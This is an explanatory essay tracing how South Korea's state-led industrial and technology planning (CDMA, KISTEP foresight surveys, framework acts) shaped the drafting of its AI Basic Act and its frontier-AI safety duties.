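# How Korea's state-led technology planning shapes its AI safety rules

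## State-led industrial development in Korea, 1961 to the 1990s

South Korea's AI Basic Act, the country's general law on artificial intelligence, came into force on 22 January 2026. Among other things, it requires companies that build the largest AI systems to find and reduce their risks. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) enforces that duty. It also promotes the AI industry by paying for research, supplying scarce computing equipment and running a contest in which Korean firms build AI models with state support. If one of those firms neglected its safety duties, the ministry that had backed it would have to order it to stop.

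Korea has combined promotion and control in this way for most of its modern history. Between 1961 and the 1990s its governments picked industries, set targets for them, steered credit to them and monitored the results. Income per head rose from about $160 in 1960 to $20,000 by 2007, according to *How Can Korea be a Role Model for Catch-up Development?* (Lee, 2009). The legacy of this period for regulators is disputed. *Defining risk in AI legislation* (2024) argues that Koreans still tend to discuss promotion and regulation as a binary choice, and that competitiveness often takes priority over possible harms. But the Korean state of the 1970s was also known for making very large companies do things they would not have chosen to do, much as a safety regulator must.

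### The developmental state

A developmental state makes industrial growth its first aim and steers private firms towards it through planning, credit and conditional support. The American political scientist Chalmers Johnson popularised the term with his 1982 book *MITI and the Japanese Miracle*, a study of Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry. Johnson argued that Japanese officials decided which industries the country should have, while the US government mostly set the rules of competition and left the choice of industries to the market. He called the American pattern the "regulatory state". So from the start, the theory associated writing and enforcing rules for private conduct with a different kind of state.

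The economist Amsden (1989), in *Asia's Next Giant*, applied the argument to Korea and explained how state direction worked there. Every country that industrialised late subsidised its firms. Amsden wrote that Turkey and India gave most of the money away, while Korea attached stringent performance standards to it. The chaebol, Korea's large family-controlled business groups, could borrow at interest rates below inflation, so they repaid less in purchasing power than they had borrowed. In return, the government insisted that they invest the money productively rather than speculate with it. Firms with a protected home market also had to export. Scholars call this bargain reciprocity, or, more plainly, conditional support. The American Prospect's *East Asia's Challenge* (1990) adds that all the successful developmental states disciplined labour, but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were unusual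 in disciplining business too.

Exports were a good condition for state support because they were hard to fake. Foreign buyers had no reason to buy Korean goods just to please a ministry. Sanctions were seldom explicit, and the state could impose them without a law against what the firm had done. The state controlled the banks, so a firm that didn't follow government policy might get no answer to its loan application. It might also face a tax audit.

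Amsden did not think that every government could copy the method at will. She attributed the Korean state's ability to discipline big business partly to a civil service that recruited on merit, militarism, a scarcity of raw materials and a very active student movement, which mobilised the public and kept the government honest. The student movement matters for what follows because it was a check from outside the government and firms.

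In *Embedded Autonomy*, the sociologist Evans (1995) compared the computer industries of Brazil, India and Korea in the 1970s and 1980s to work out what kind of state could lead industrial development. Evans concluded that officials need both independence from industry and close ties to it. Selective recruitment and long careers make officials loyal to their organisation, which gives them some independence from the people they deal with. Dense ties to industry give them the information they need to steer it, regular channels for negotiating goals, and private partners to carry out their plans. Officials with only these ties would end up serving particular firms. Evans called the combination "embedded autonomy" and judged that Korea came close to it, while Brazil and India achieved it only in part.

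Evans also classified the roles states play in industry. A state acts as a "custodian" when it polices and restricts firms. It practices "midwifery" when it helps new firms start with tariffs and subsidies, and "husbandry" when it prods and assists existing ones. Korea mostly practiced midwifery and husbandry. Brazil and India, in Evans's account, were held back by restrictive rule-making and by running state-owned computer makers.

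Neither Amsden nor Evans was writing about safety rules, so any prediction about regulation extends their arguments. Amsden's mechanism implies that a ministry can hold a company to a standard when it can measure the result and controls something the company needs, as it does with a Korean AI firm that depends on state-supplied chips. If a foreign developer needs nothing from the Korean government, a ministry used to working through favours would have to rely on ordinary legal penalties.

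Evans's theory suggests that officials who talk to engineers every week know things that most regulators never learn. But the state's ties were to industrial capital and left out other social groups, an arrangement Evans described as exclusionary, so people who stood to suffer from a technology had no comparable channel to officials. Successful promotion also reduces the state's leverage over firms. Evans found that as Korean computer firms grew strong enough to attract foreign partners, they came to rely on those partners' technology and markets and needed the state less.

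### Planners and institutes

General Park Chung-hee took power in a coup in May 1961. That summer the new government set up the Economic Planning Board, which drafted the national plan and controlled the budget, so it could fund what it planned. The first five-year economic plan began in 1962 and ran alongside a five-year plan for telecommunications.

These plans needed engineers, and in 1966 the government founded the Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST) as a research body outside the civil service. According to ETRI's official history, it did so because the country's only earlier institute of any size, an atomic energy institute founded in 1959, was too narrow to serve industry at large. KIST covered materials, machinery, electronics, chemistry and food, and was the model for what Koreans call a government-funded research institute.

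During the heavy-industry drive of 1973 to 1979, the state pushed the chaebol into steel, ships, machinery and chemicals. Amsden found that it financed this mainly with foreign loans. Foreign debt was nonetheless about the same share of national product at the end of the period as at the beginning, which Amsden took as a sign that the borrowed money had been used productively. *Excelsior*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that the chemical industry bought turnkey plants with training included, machinery makers licensed foreign designs, and the government created research institutes to work with both.

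At the end of 1976, KIST's offshoots became nine specialised institutes. Some were forerunners of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), which now houses Korea's AI Safety Institute. The electronics institute started with 5.1 billion won of domestic money and a $29 million loan from the World Bank. When a new military regime forced sixteen institutes to merge into eight in 1980, the World Bank objected to merging the institute it had helped fund, and the government left it separate. The merger that created ETRI did not take place until March 1985.

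ETRI's first great success was TDX, a digital telephone exchange. Korea had a long waiting list for telephone lines, but the trade ministry and the manufacturers thought a domestic exchange was impossible. To get 24 billion won for a five-year programme, ETRI's leaders gave the communications minister a written pledge to accept any punishment if they failed. ETRI people still call the pledge the "TDX blood oath". Field trials began in 1982, and exchanges were in service by 1984. According to a study summarised in *Keeping Pace with Globalisation* (Mani, 2005), the average price of a digital exchange in Korea fell from $491 a line in 1989 to about $237 in 1993, once foreign suppliers faced a local rival.

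In *우리나라 복합시스템 제품의 기술혁신패턴*, a study of how Korea develops large technical systems, Song (1997) reports that the makers of TDX had a guaranteed market and that sales were divided among them. The firms therefore had little incentive to improve the product. The state had set a demanding condition for the prototype but hardly any for what followed.

### The CDMA mobile standard

Koreans most often cite CDMA (code division multiple access) as proof that the method works. CDMA lets many mobile phones share the same radio band at once by marking each call with its own code. Its main rival around 1990 was TDMA, which gives calls turns in very short time slots.

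ETRI, which chose the technology, proposed a digital mobile system to the Ministry of Communications in 1988, and a state-funded project to develop a TDMA system began the next year. Then Qualcomm, a young American company, announced a CDMA system. According to ETRI's *The Key Player that Opened the 1 Phone Per Person Era*, the engineers expected CDMA to carry ten times as many users as the analogue network and three times as many as TDMA. They also had an industrial policy motive. Europe and North America were close to selling TDMA equipment, so a Korean version would have left the country dependent on foreign technology again. Nobody had yet run a commercial CDMA network, and Korean manufacturers preferred GSM, the European standard. For a time, the researchers spent more time persuading people than doing research. ETRI signed a joint development agreement with Qualcomm on 6 May 1991.

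The programme cost about 99.6 billion won between 1989 and 1996, including payments to Qualcomm for joint development, according to Song. The state supported the research, and manufacturers sent engineers to work at ETRI and Qualcomm, 34 from each company from April 1994. Manufacturers also paid royalties on handsets, which the Ministry of Information and Communication's *CDMA 이동통신시스템 개발 및 방식선정 추진현황*, an official chronology, gives as 5.25% of domestic sales and 5.75% of exports. Over ten years, Korean handset makers paid Qualcomm about $2.63 billion, according to ministry figures in Fierce Wireless' *SPOTLIGHT*.

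The manufacturers Samsung, Hyundai, Maxon and Goldstar (later LG) joined in December 1992. ETRI gave each part of the network to two competing firms. Samsung and Hyundai built the control stations, Goldstar and Hyundai the base stations, and Samsung and Goldstar the exchanges. ETRI fitted the parts together and passed the complete design back to the companies. To save time, it reused its own TDX exchange over the objections of Qualcomm, which wanted a newer switching method.

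The communications ministry created demand for CDMA equipment. On 15 June 1993 it decided that the country's new second mobile operator would have to use CDMA, and according to Song, it wanted operators to provide the service with Korean-made equipment. Operators could still buy some foreign equipment. RCR Wireless News' *CDMA Receives a Cool Reception in South Korea* reported that the first operator, Korea Mobile Telecom, had also signed a five-year equipment contract with the American company AT&T, which valued it at $540 million. The trade ministry was still arguing for TDMA, and the communications ministry responded by bringing the CDMA deadline forward two years, to 1995.

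A project office inside Korea Mobile Telecom set the system's requirements, made manufacturers compete with one another as suppliers, and then ran a certification test of about a thousand items that they had to pass to enter this market. The required call success rate was 95%, and the firms reached 98%, according to ETRI's *CDMA* (2015). ETRI had made the first trial call on 17 April 1994. Commercial service opened in early 1996, the first in the world, and by ETRI's count Korean companies made all of the 1.02 million handsets sold in the country by the end of that year.

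Much of this account comes from ETRI, which has an interest in presenting it favorably. Mani points out that the original designs were Qualcomm's, and Song is also less positive about the outcome. Handsets became a major export, but Korean network equipment competed poorly abroad, partly because someone else owned the underlying patents, and each improvement raised the question of rights again. Still, a research institute in a poor country had chosen an unproven technology against the wishes of the country's own industry, and had it working within five years.

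The certification test is the most encouraging sign that the same method could enforce a safety rule, because it set a numerical requirement and a body other than the manufacturers ran it. But that body was going to buy the equipment and would lose subscribers if calls dropped, so it had its own reason to be strict. The manufacturers wanted to pass because passing gave them access to a national market. Nobody in the programme had to make a company accept a burden that brought it no benefit. All the manufacturers that took the test passed, so the case gives no evidence of what the ministry would have done if one had failed.

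The choice of a mobile standard shows how close ties shape a decision. In 1994 and 1995 the ministry, by then the Ministry of Information and Communication, had to choose a standard for a new generation of mobile services. Samsung, LG, Hyundai, Maxon and the two mobile operators, which all had a stake in CDMA, wanted it to be the only standard. Daewoo, Hanwha and Korea Telecom, which had not been among the CDMA project's manufacturers, wanted to allow TDMA as well. ETRI set up a committee of experts from industry, universities and institutes and held two public hearings, each attended by 500 or more people. In October 1995 it recommended CDMA alone, and the ministry agreed three weeks later. The consultation was real, but ETRI had organised it after developing the winning technology itself, and the audience at the hearings consisted of specialists.

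The government also disciplined ETRI, though withdrawing support from a research team is easier than withdrawing it from a chaebol. ETRI spent three years on a third-generation mobile phone system, but its version failed to become the international standard. According to ETRI's *Ushering in the Third Generation*, the ministry ended its support for system development in February 1999 and told the institute to work on component technologies instead.

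CDMA remains a reference point for Korean AI policy and business. In April 2026, thirty years after the launch, SK Telecom (formerly Korea Mobile Telecom) presented its plans for an "AI highway" of networks, data centres and models as a continuation of the CDMA work, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SKT Vows to Build "AI Highway" for 6G Era*.

### Memory chips

In the joint memory-chip programme, by contrast, the state funded research without reserving a home market. In October 1986 ETRI began to develop a 4-megabit DRAM, a memory chip that holds about four million bits, with university researchers and three direct rivals, Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai. By March 1989 they had a prototype for mass production with a yield of one working chip in five. A second programme, with the same firms and some thirty universities, produced a 16-megabit prototype in 1991 and a 64-megabit chip in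 1993, at the same time as Japan. ETRI's history credits the know-how accumulated in this work for the 256-megabit chip of 1994, the first in the world.

Lee thinks the literature on Korea focuses too much on the government. For Lee, the main lesson is that private firms learned to do their own research, with the mid-1980s as the turning point. Korea's spending on research and development was 0.5% of national income in 1965, 0.56% in 1980 and 2.65% in 2000. Koreans filed around fifty American patent applications a year in the early 1980s and more than 5,000 in 2000. Lee does not deny that public research, joint projects and tax breaks helped, so Lee and Amsden disagree partly about emphasis. But the difference matters in practice, because once companies hold the technical knowledge, officials need their help to set targets or judge results, as was already true of memory chips by 1990.

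### Favouritism and the 1997 crisis

Conditional support depends on a credible threat to withdraw it. If a chaebol with tens of thousands of workers misses its targets and the state cuts off its credit, the workers lose their jobs, suppliers fail, and the banks that lent on official instructions are left with bad loans. The chaebol can foresee this, so it has reason to doubt the threat. Economists call the result moral hazard, meaning that a borrower takes larger risks because somebody else will bear the losses. Discretion also invites bribery, because firms have a reason to bribe officials who can grant or refuse loans without explanation.

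The events of 1997 strongly supported both complaints. Hanbo, a heavily indebted steel group, collapsed in January, and prosecutors established that its founder had bribed politicians and bankers to keep the loans coming. Other groups followed, including the carmaker Kia. By the end of the year, the thirty largest chaebol owed, on average, about five times their own capital. Foreign banks stopped renewing short-term loans, and in December the government accepted a rescue of about $58 billion led by the International Monetary Fund.

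The economist Ha-Joon Chang, a defender of the Korean model, has argued instead that the 1997 crisis came from the dismantling of state discipline. The government had folded the Economic Planning Board into the finance ministry in 1994, loosened its control over investment, and let lightly supervised merchant banks borrow short-term abroad. This argument explains the foreign debt and the timing of the crisis well, but it is less convincing on Hanbo, whose loans came through the kind of political channel that the old system had relied on.

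Both processes were probably at work. Evans had written two years before the crash that the two were linked, because success had made the chaebol too strong for the state to control with the methods that had built them. This is a problem for anyone hoping that the planning tradition will help with AI safety, because the state was most effective against firms that were small or poor enough to need it. The companies that build the largest AI models are neither small nor poor, at least outside Korea. After 1993, Korean governments turned increasingly to expert forecasts of coming technologies and to framework acts, which set goals for a field and leave most of the detail to later rules.

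### Frontier AI and the levels of Korean law

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The word "frontier" moves: a model that belongs to it one year may be ordinary the next. Lawmakers who want to single out such models before anyone has tested them often use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs while training the model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. For the common kind of language model a standard approximation is

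$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. This is a total, like the distance on a car's odometer. The similar-looking FLOP/s measures the speed of a computer and says nothing about how long it ran. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, since better methods get more ability out of the same number of operations.

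A safety framework is a developer's published account of which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if a model poses one. For instance, a company might promise to withhold a model that could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon until the company has safeguards that work. Unless the law requires otherwise, the company writes the framework, runs the tests and decides whether it has kept its promises.

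Korean rules come in layers, and a rule's layer determines who can change it. The National Assembly passes an act. After the cabinet deliberates, the president issues an enforcement decree that fills in what the act leaves open, such as a numerical threshold, but only within what the act delegates. A ministry can add its own ordinance below the decree. Below that, a minister sets technical details in notices, which bind companies when an act or decree delegates the matter to the minister. Guidelines are the lowest layer. They explain how the ministry interprets the law and what it would like companies to do, and the ministry can rewrite them on its own. A company that ignores a guideline breaks no law, but it may be reluctant to do so if it is also applying to that ministry for computing equipment.

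## Technology forecasting, five-year plans and framework laws, 1993 to 2019

In December 1987 Koreans directly elected a president for the first time in sixteen years, after mass protests forced the military government to allow it. Under the new constitution, a president serves one five-year term. Kim Young-sam's government, which took office in 1993, gave up much of its control over credit and investment and closed the Economic Planning Board. But the Framework Act on Science and Technology, a 2001 law, requires the government to write a five-year plan for the field, and the government adopted the sixth plan in June 2026.

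Technology planning survived partly because it had already separated from economic planning. According to a 2023 OECD account, the government supported research as part of its national development policy until the 1980s. In 1982 the science ministry started its own national research programme, with its own statute. Around the same time, the OECD adds, the government began organising rival firms into research consortia, including one for memory chips. So when the economic planners lost their ministry, the technology planners still had a budget and a law. Five-year plans also happened to fit the presidential term under the new constitution, so each incoming president could have one.

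### Is Korea still a developmental state?

Scholars disagree about how much of Korea's developmental state is left. Iain Pirie, in *The Korean Developmental State* (2008), argues that after the 1997 crisis Korea rebuilt itself on neoliberal lines, with an independent central bank, a financial regulator and open capital markets, and so lost the means to direct investment. Elizabeth Thurbon, in *Developmental Mindset* (2016), gives more weight to officials' aims and finds that many officials still regard industrial competitiveness as a central task of the state, and that they returned to using public finance for it.

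Joseph Wong's *Betting on Biotech* (2011) gives a different reason to doubt state-led technology planning. A government catching up in steel or telephone exchanges knows the technology works because someone else already sells it. In biotechnology, nobody knew which line of research would succeed, so officials in Korea, Taiwan and Singapore could no longer pick winners and spread their support across several lines instead.

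Recent evidence supports both camps. The OECD found that Korea has no development vision covering the whole of government, and that the science ministry's long-term strategy is not linked to an economic one. This is a clear change from the 1970s. However, *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024), a history of Korean AI governance, describes an "outsized role" for the government even where it leaves companies to regulate themselves. The government moves them towards its goals with incentives, administrative guidance and direct talks.

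Much of the disagreement between Pirie and Thurbon is about definitions. Pirie looks mainly at the state's instruments and Thurbon at its aims, so both can be right. That would be awkward for safety rules, because officials would still have reasons to go easy on companies but would have lost much of their power to be strict. Officials still hand out research money, but a grant gives them less influence than a loan at an interest rate below inflation, and companies now pay for about three-quarters of Korean research themselves.

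### Surveying thousands of experts

In a technology foresight, the state asks experts which technologies will arrive, and when, so that it can plan for them. Korea began its first foresight in 1993, a year after launching a research programme meant to raise its science to the level of the G7 countries. The Science and Technology Policy Institute (STEPI), a state think tank, ran the foresight. In 1999 the government split off part of STEPI to form the Korea Institute of S&T Evaluation and Planning (KISTEP). 梁曉昀, a researcher at National Taiwan University, attributes the split to conflicts between ministries. KISTEP has since run the foresights for the science ministry, while STEPI studies policy and advises on the plans.

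The 2001 act made foresight a regular duty, and KISTEP now carries it out about every five years. *Foresight for Science and Technology Priority Setting in Korea* (Choi and Choi, 2015), by two KISTEP managers, is the main account of the early rounds. *Analysis on Results and Changes in Recent Forecasting of Earthquake and Space* (Ahn, 2022), by a researcher at the state geoscience institute, covers the later ones.

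| Foresight | Date | Looks ahead to | Technologies listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1993–1994 | 2015 | 1,174 |
| Second | 1998–1999 | 2025 | 1,155 |
| Third | 2003–2004 | 2030 | 761 |
| Fourth | 2010–2012 | 2035 | 652 |
| Fifth | 2016–2017 | 2040 | 267 |
| Sixth | 2022 | 2045 | 241 |

The first five foresights all used the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Committees first draw up a list of technologies. In the fourth foresight, they identified 601 of the 652 technologies by asking what Korean society would need, and the other 51 from trends in patents and scientific papers. KISTEP then sends a questionnaire about the list to experts across the country. It summarises the answers and sends the same people the same questions again with the summary, so that they can revise their views.

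An engineer might answer in the first round that household robots will be common by 2035. A few weeks later the questionnaire comes back with a note that half of the respondents chose dates between 2026 and 2030. The engineer can keep 2035 or change it. Because the answers are anonymous, a famous professor cannot pressure a junior researcher into agreeing. But some people will still move towards the middle just to conform, and their second-round answers won't reflect what they know.

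The number of people who answered the second survey round rose from 1,198 in Korea's first technology foresight to 5,450 in its fourth. Respondents to the fourth judged which country led in each technology, how far behind Korea was, when the technology would work and when ordinary people would use it. They put Korea at 63.4% of the leader's level on average, and named the United States as a leader in 495 of the 652 technologies.

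Respondents also said what the government should do. The most common answer was more research funding, at 31.6%. "System improvements", which probably means changes to laws and institutions, came last at 7.1%. This is not very surprising, since most respondents were specialists in the technologies.

### What the forecasts said about AI

For the fifth foresight, KISTEP began asking when a technology would start to spread quickly through society. The science ministry explained the idea in a book for the general public, *기술이 세상을 바꾸는 순간* ("The moment technology changes the world", 2017). The book uses a rule of thumb from the American sociologist Everett Rogers, who divided the users of any new product into groups. Innovators are the first 2.5% and early adopters the next 13.5%. Once both groups have the product, or 16% of its eventual users, it tends to spread quickly.

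The committees cut a list of 45 candidates to 24 technologies and wrote a threshold for each. Between October and December 2016, 2,691 experts answered both rounds of the survey. One of the 24 technologies was "cognitive computing", and its threshold was the point at which 16% of smartphone users would have a personal AI assistant that understood and talked with them. The experts expected this in 2024 for the world and in 2027 for Korea. They expected robots in 8% of homes by 2024, and by 2028 in Korea. Rollable screens were the only technology for which they thought Korea would reach the threshold as early as any other country.

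The sixth foresight, from 2022, is the latest KISTEP has completed. It covers 241 technologies in six fields, including 41 in digital transformation, and lists 15 innovations likely to have the largest effects. According to Ahn, the experts expected the United States to reach the take-off point first in all 15. Ahn mentions AI as a component of other systems, such as a public data platform that would predict natural disasters and warn people. The results were out by August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

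KISTEP is working on the seventh foresight, which looks ahead to 2050. It was due to present first-year results in May 2026, with "AI·digital transformation and technological innovation" as one of five megatrends, according to Asia Business Daily's *'AI, Climate, and Demographic Cliff' Approaching Simultaneously*.

The take-off dates help officials estimate when a market will open and how far behind Korean firms are likely to be, but they are much less useful for deciding what a company should test before it releases a model. KISTEP could ask the same experts about such tests, and few governments have such a long list of people to ask. In the fifth foresight, it asked them what the government should do to help each technology spread.

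### How good were the forecasts?

KISTEP has checked the results of its first foresight, which predicted that 1,109 technologies would exist by 2010. Choi and Choi report that 470 of them did and another 331 did in part. Counting both groups, they calculate an accuracy of 72.2%.

That figure is generous, since it drops to 42.4% without the partial successes. Choi and Choi concede that counting a technology as partly realised could depend on the evaluator's point of view or on how vaguely the original forecast described it. KISTEP was also evaluating a forecasting exercise from its own programme. The evaluation covers only technologies on the list, so it leaves out important ones that the experts never thought of.

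Another problem is that the forecasts were partly plans. The state used them to decide what to fund, and a funded technology is more likely to be developed. The ministry's book acknowledges this and compares Korea to a student who expects to need two years to prepare for an exam but could do it in one by working harder.

Japan runs similar surveys, and Ahn compared its results from 2015 and 2019. For many technologies, the dates experts predicted in 2019 were four to ten years later than those predicted in 2015. The expected date for solar power from space, for example, moved from 2030 to 2040.

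Some of the dates forecast in the fifth foresight have since passed. Its date for AI assistants looks accurate, as ChatGPT and its rivals had hundreds of millions of users by 2024. But the same experts, using the same method, did badly on self-driving cars, which they expected to make up 12% of new car sales worldwide in 2023. It would therefore be unwise to base a safety rule on a forecast of when a dangerous ability will appear. The rule could instead apply whenever a test finds the ability.

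### From forecast to five-year plan

The Science and Technology Basic Plan is the government's top-level science and technology plan. Choi and Choi describe how the fourth foresight fed into the third plan, which covered 2013 to 2017. The ministries that fund research and the committees in charge of the national research budget narrowed the 652 technologies to 120 "national strategic technologies". Officials then drew up a roadmap for each. Every two years KISTEP compares Korea's level in these technologies with that of the United States, China, Japan and the European Union, and the results go back into the roadmaps.

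Later governments wanted shorter lists. In 2021, while the next plan was being drafted, Asia Business Daily reported a cut in the number of national strategic technologies from 100 to 20 (*'Key Investment' National Strategic Technologies Reduced Sharply from 100 to 20*). The drafters planned to consult STEPI and two state economic institutes as well as scientists. They also had a strategy for 2045 to follow, which the government had announced in 2020. According to the newspaper, that strategy described a future with spaceplanes that fly from Seoul to New York in two hours.

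The latest plan gives AI a much more prominent place. The government confirmed it on 26 June 2026, with more than 200 trillion won for research over five years and the goal of making Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, as 이 (2026) reported in *AI 3대 강국 도약 목표…5년간 R&D 200조 투자*. That September the ministry added an investment strategy, which the 2001 act also requires every five years. Song Yun-seop of the Electronic Times, a Korean technology newspaper, wrote that the strategy aims to end "catch-up growth" and have Korea own technologies that nobody can replace. The government has also started another strategy for 2045, led by a deputy prime minister and the president of the university KAIST, according to Asia Business Daily's *100 Years of Liberation, Aiming for Science and Technology G3*.

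These plans guide ministries and research institutes but, like ministry guidelines, do not bind companies. They can affect how a great deal of money is spent, and an official whose technology is on the list has a strong argument for funding when budgets are set.

### Technology impact assessment

The 2001 act does require the government to consider the harm new technologies might do. Under Article 14, the government must assess in advance how they will affect the economy, society, culture, ethics and the environment, and reflect the results in its policies. KISTEP's *Foresight* page lists both this technology impact assessment and foresight among the institute's tasks.

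KISTEP assesses one technology every year, which it chooses with the help of the foresight list. The subject was big data in 2012 and 3D printing in 2013. Choi and Choi write that KISTEP consults social scientists, humanities scholars and members of the public as well as engineers. This is a broader group than the audience of specialists at the 1995 hearings on mobile standards. The results go into research plans for the technology, the Basic Plan, and policies meant to limit any harm the technology causes.

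In 2015 the government assessed gene editing and artificial intelligence, so Korea was officially reviewing AI's social effects before most of the public had thought about them. But Article 14 places its duty on the government. An assessment can include recommendations for developers, and a ministry can take them up, but developers have to comply only if another law requires it. Parliament did not pass a general law with safety duties for AI developers until December 2024.

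In the fourth foresight exercise, experts were asked for the first time whether a technology might cause harm once many people used it. Their examples included gene therapy for fetuses, a reactor process that makes plutonium, and "life log" devices that record everything a person sees and hears. KISTEP wrote scenarios covering the good and bad effects of six of the technologies.

The planners sometimes had an odd sense of what counted as a bad effect. Choi and Choi reproduce a cheerful scenario about a family in 2035 in which nobody seems worried about how a depression drug is used. The daughter takes it for depression, the authorities use it to rehabilitate offenders because it regulates "crime-related emotions", and students take it before exams.

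### The framework act

The 2001 act is one of many Korean framework acts, which Park and colleagues define as umbrella laws that provide a basis for further laws and policies. Most have similar parts. They open with goals and definitions, then require a minister to write a basic plan every few years. A committee of ministers and outside experts, usually under the president or prime minister, approves the plan and settles disputes between ministries. A public institute or policy centre does the research. The longest chapters tend to cover promotion, which can mean research funding, training, technical standards, or help for small firms. Any duties for companies are usually light, and often a company need only "endeavour" to do something.

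Informatisation policy, the effort to spread computers and networks through government, business and homes, is a good example. The Framework Act on Informatization Promotion, which came into force in January 1996, required a basic plan, set up a committee under the prime minister, and created a fund for research and infrastructure, to which telecom companies contributed. An existing public body, the National Computerization Agency, supplied the expertise. Within a few years Korea had more broadband connections per head than any other country. Fierce competition between operators and a population living in apartment blocks also helped a lot, but the act's part in this growth helps explain why officials wanted to use the same design again.

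Framework laws are also easy to pass, because promoting technology is popular and legislators can leave the harder question of who must bear the burdens to a later decree. But the provisions that restrict anyone may have no agency or budget to enforce them.

According to Park and colleagues, the government drafted a Robot Ethics Charter in 2007 under Article 18 of a new law to promote intelligent robots. The charter was arguably one of the first of its kind in the world, and the government hoped that an ethical foundation would help the industry grow. Successive governments then worked hard to get robots into factories, and by 2022 Korea was the world's fourth-largest market for industrial robots. Parliament extended the promotion law for another ten years, to June 2028. But the charter was still a draft in 2024, although some scholars had tried to revive it with a new version in 2018.

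Park and colleagues suggest that there was little demand for a charter because most Korean robots work in factories, where the public rarely sees them. This explanation seems right but incomplete. It also means that the ethical part of the law depended on public pressure, while officials worked on the promotional part every day.

### AlphaGo and the companies' institute

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, by four games to one in Seoul. Go is a popular board game in Korea, and most people had thought computers could not yet beat a top professional. Park and colleagues describe the public's shock as "palpable" but find that the overall effect on opinion was positive. People were fascinated by what the technology could do, and government documents after the match had the same tone.

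The last game between Lee Sedol and AlphaGo was on 15 March 2016. Two days later, the government announced that it would spend 1 trillion won, then about $860 million, on AI and related technologies over five years. It also announced a new research institute funded by large companies. Samsung, LG, Hyundai Motor, SK Telecom, KT and Naver were among the founders, and each contributed 3 billion won. The institute opened that autumn, and opposition lawmakers accused the science ministry of pressuring the companies to contribute.

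The episode suggests that Korean officials could still get big companies to pay for a public project quickly and without a law, nearly two decades after the 1997 crisis. But 3 billion won is a trivial sum for Samsung, and the companies had reason to want a good relationship with the ministry. Their payment doesn't show that they would have accepted a real burden, such as delaying a product for safety tests, just because an official asked.

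The legal risks of making requests of companies also became much clearer within a year. President Park Geun-hye's office had got dozens of companies to give about 77 billion won to two foundations linked to her friend. When the Constitutional Court removed Park from office in March 2017, it held that these demands had violated the companies' property rights and their freedom to run their businesses. Officials in the 1970s could discipline a firm by ignoring its loan application, but their successors have to consider whether they could defend a request in court, which gives them a reason to prefer written rules or a genuinely voluntary agreement.

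In December 2016 several ministries responded to AlphaGo with a master plan for an "intelligent information society", which named an ethical and legal framework as one of the main tasks. The government set up a presidential committee on the "fourth industrial revolution" in 2017 to carry out the plan. In 2018 the ministry and two partners published Korea's first official ethics principles for intelligent information technologies: publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency. Their content later went into Article 62 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatisation, which succeeded the 1996 informatisation law.

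Members of parliament also used the familiar framework-law model. Between February and July 2017 they proposed three framework acts, on the intelligent information society, the fourth industrial revolution and robotics, but none passed. Park and colleagues found that some of the bills proposed after AlphaGo were vague about their purpose or had conflicting goals.

### The National AI Strategy of 2019

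On 17 December 2019 the government published its National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, under the slogan "Beyond IT Power towards AI Power". The strategy had three parts: building up the AI industry, getting the rest of the economy to use AI, and making AI "human-centred". The committee on the fourth industrial revolution became the national committee for AI. Park and colleagues call the strategy the first government initiative to deal specifically with AI's effects on society. In it, the government promised standards for trustworthy AI in line with those of other countries, but did not yet specify what they would require.

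The strategy was more definite on regulation, where its basic direction was to allow first and regulate later. Under this approach, a company may offer a new product unless a law specifically forbids it, and the state steps in once problems appear. The government planned to review existing rules in 2020 and draw up a roadmap for changing them on this basis.

Korea's history of state-led development does not by itself explain the principle of allowing new technologies first and regulating them later. In April 2019 parliament added the principle to the Framework Act on Administrative Regulations, the general law on how Korean authorities make rules, and it covered all new technologies, not only AI. Countries without a planning tradition have taken a similar approach. The United States, for example, has usually let software companies launch products without asking permission. *Defining risk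 in AI legislation* does link Korea's trouble with AI laws to a long habit of treating information technology as a source of economic growth. But Park and colleagues also record a more ordinary worry among Korean officials, that regulating a technology before they understood it might stifle it.

Allowing a product first and regulating it later works well when the harm is small, visible and easy to reverse, as it is for most products. If a shopping app recommends the wrong shoes, someone complains and the company fixes it. The approach works badly when the first serious failure could hurt a great many people, which is the case that safety rules for frontier AI are meant to cover. Few governments were thinking about that case in 2019, and Korea's strategy was mainly about catching up. The strategy also called for new basic legislation on AI. Lawmakers later wrote "allow first, regulate later"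 into a bill but then removed it.

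## How the AI Basic Act was written, 2019 to 2024

The Ministry of Science and ICT assigned the drafting of an AI law to the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body that it controls. NIA had long experience of framework acts because its predecessor, the National Computerization Agency, supplied the expertise for the 1996 informatisation law. The ministry also set up four successive expert task forces between April 2020 and August 2023. Their members were mainly lawyers from private firms, academics and other specialists, according to Sangchul Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026). Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, took part in some of the events.

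The ministry was behind the drafting, but members of parliament introduced the bills. Both the government and members can propose laws, but only government bills require advance public notice and a regulatory impact assessment, an official estimate of a rule's costs and benefits. Park writes that ministries often leave bills to members to avoid these steps, and only about 6% of Korean laws formally start with the government. In September 2022 the government said it would propose an AI framework act, but the Act that passed came from a parliamentary committee. The ministry therefore never had to publish an estimate of what the new duties would cost companies or how much harm they would prevent.

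The first bill reached parliament in July 2020, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). There was little pressure for strict rules then. In December 2020 the government published voluntary ethical standards for AI, which it said should not constrain research or burden companies unfairly.

That same month a Korean start-up, ScatterLab, launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the personality of a 20-year-old student. Hundreds of thousands of people used it within weeks, and its hateful remarks about women, disabled people and gay people caused outrage. ScatterLab had trained it on private messages without proper consent, and in April 2021 the privacy regulator fined the company for this under an existing law. But no law had required ScatterLab to test the chatbot before releasing it.

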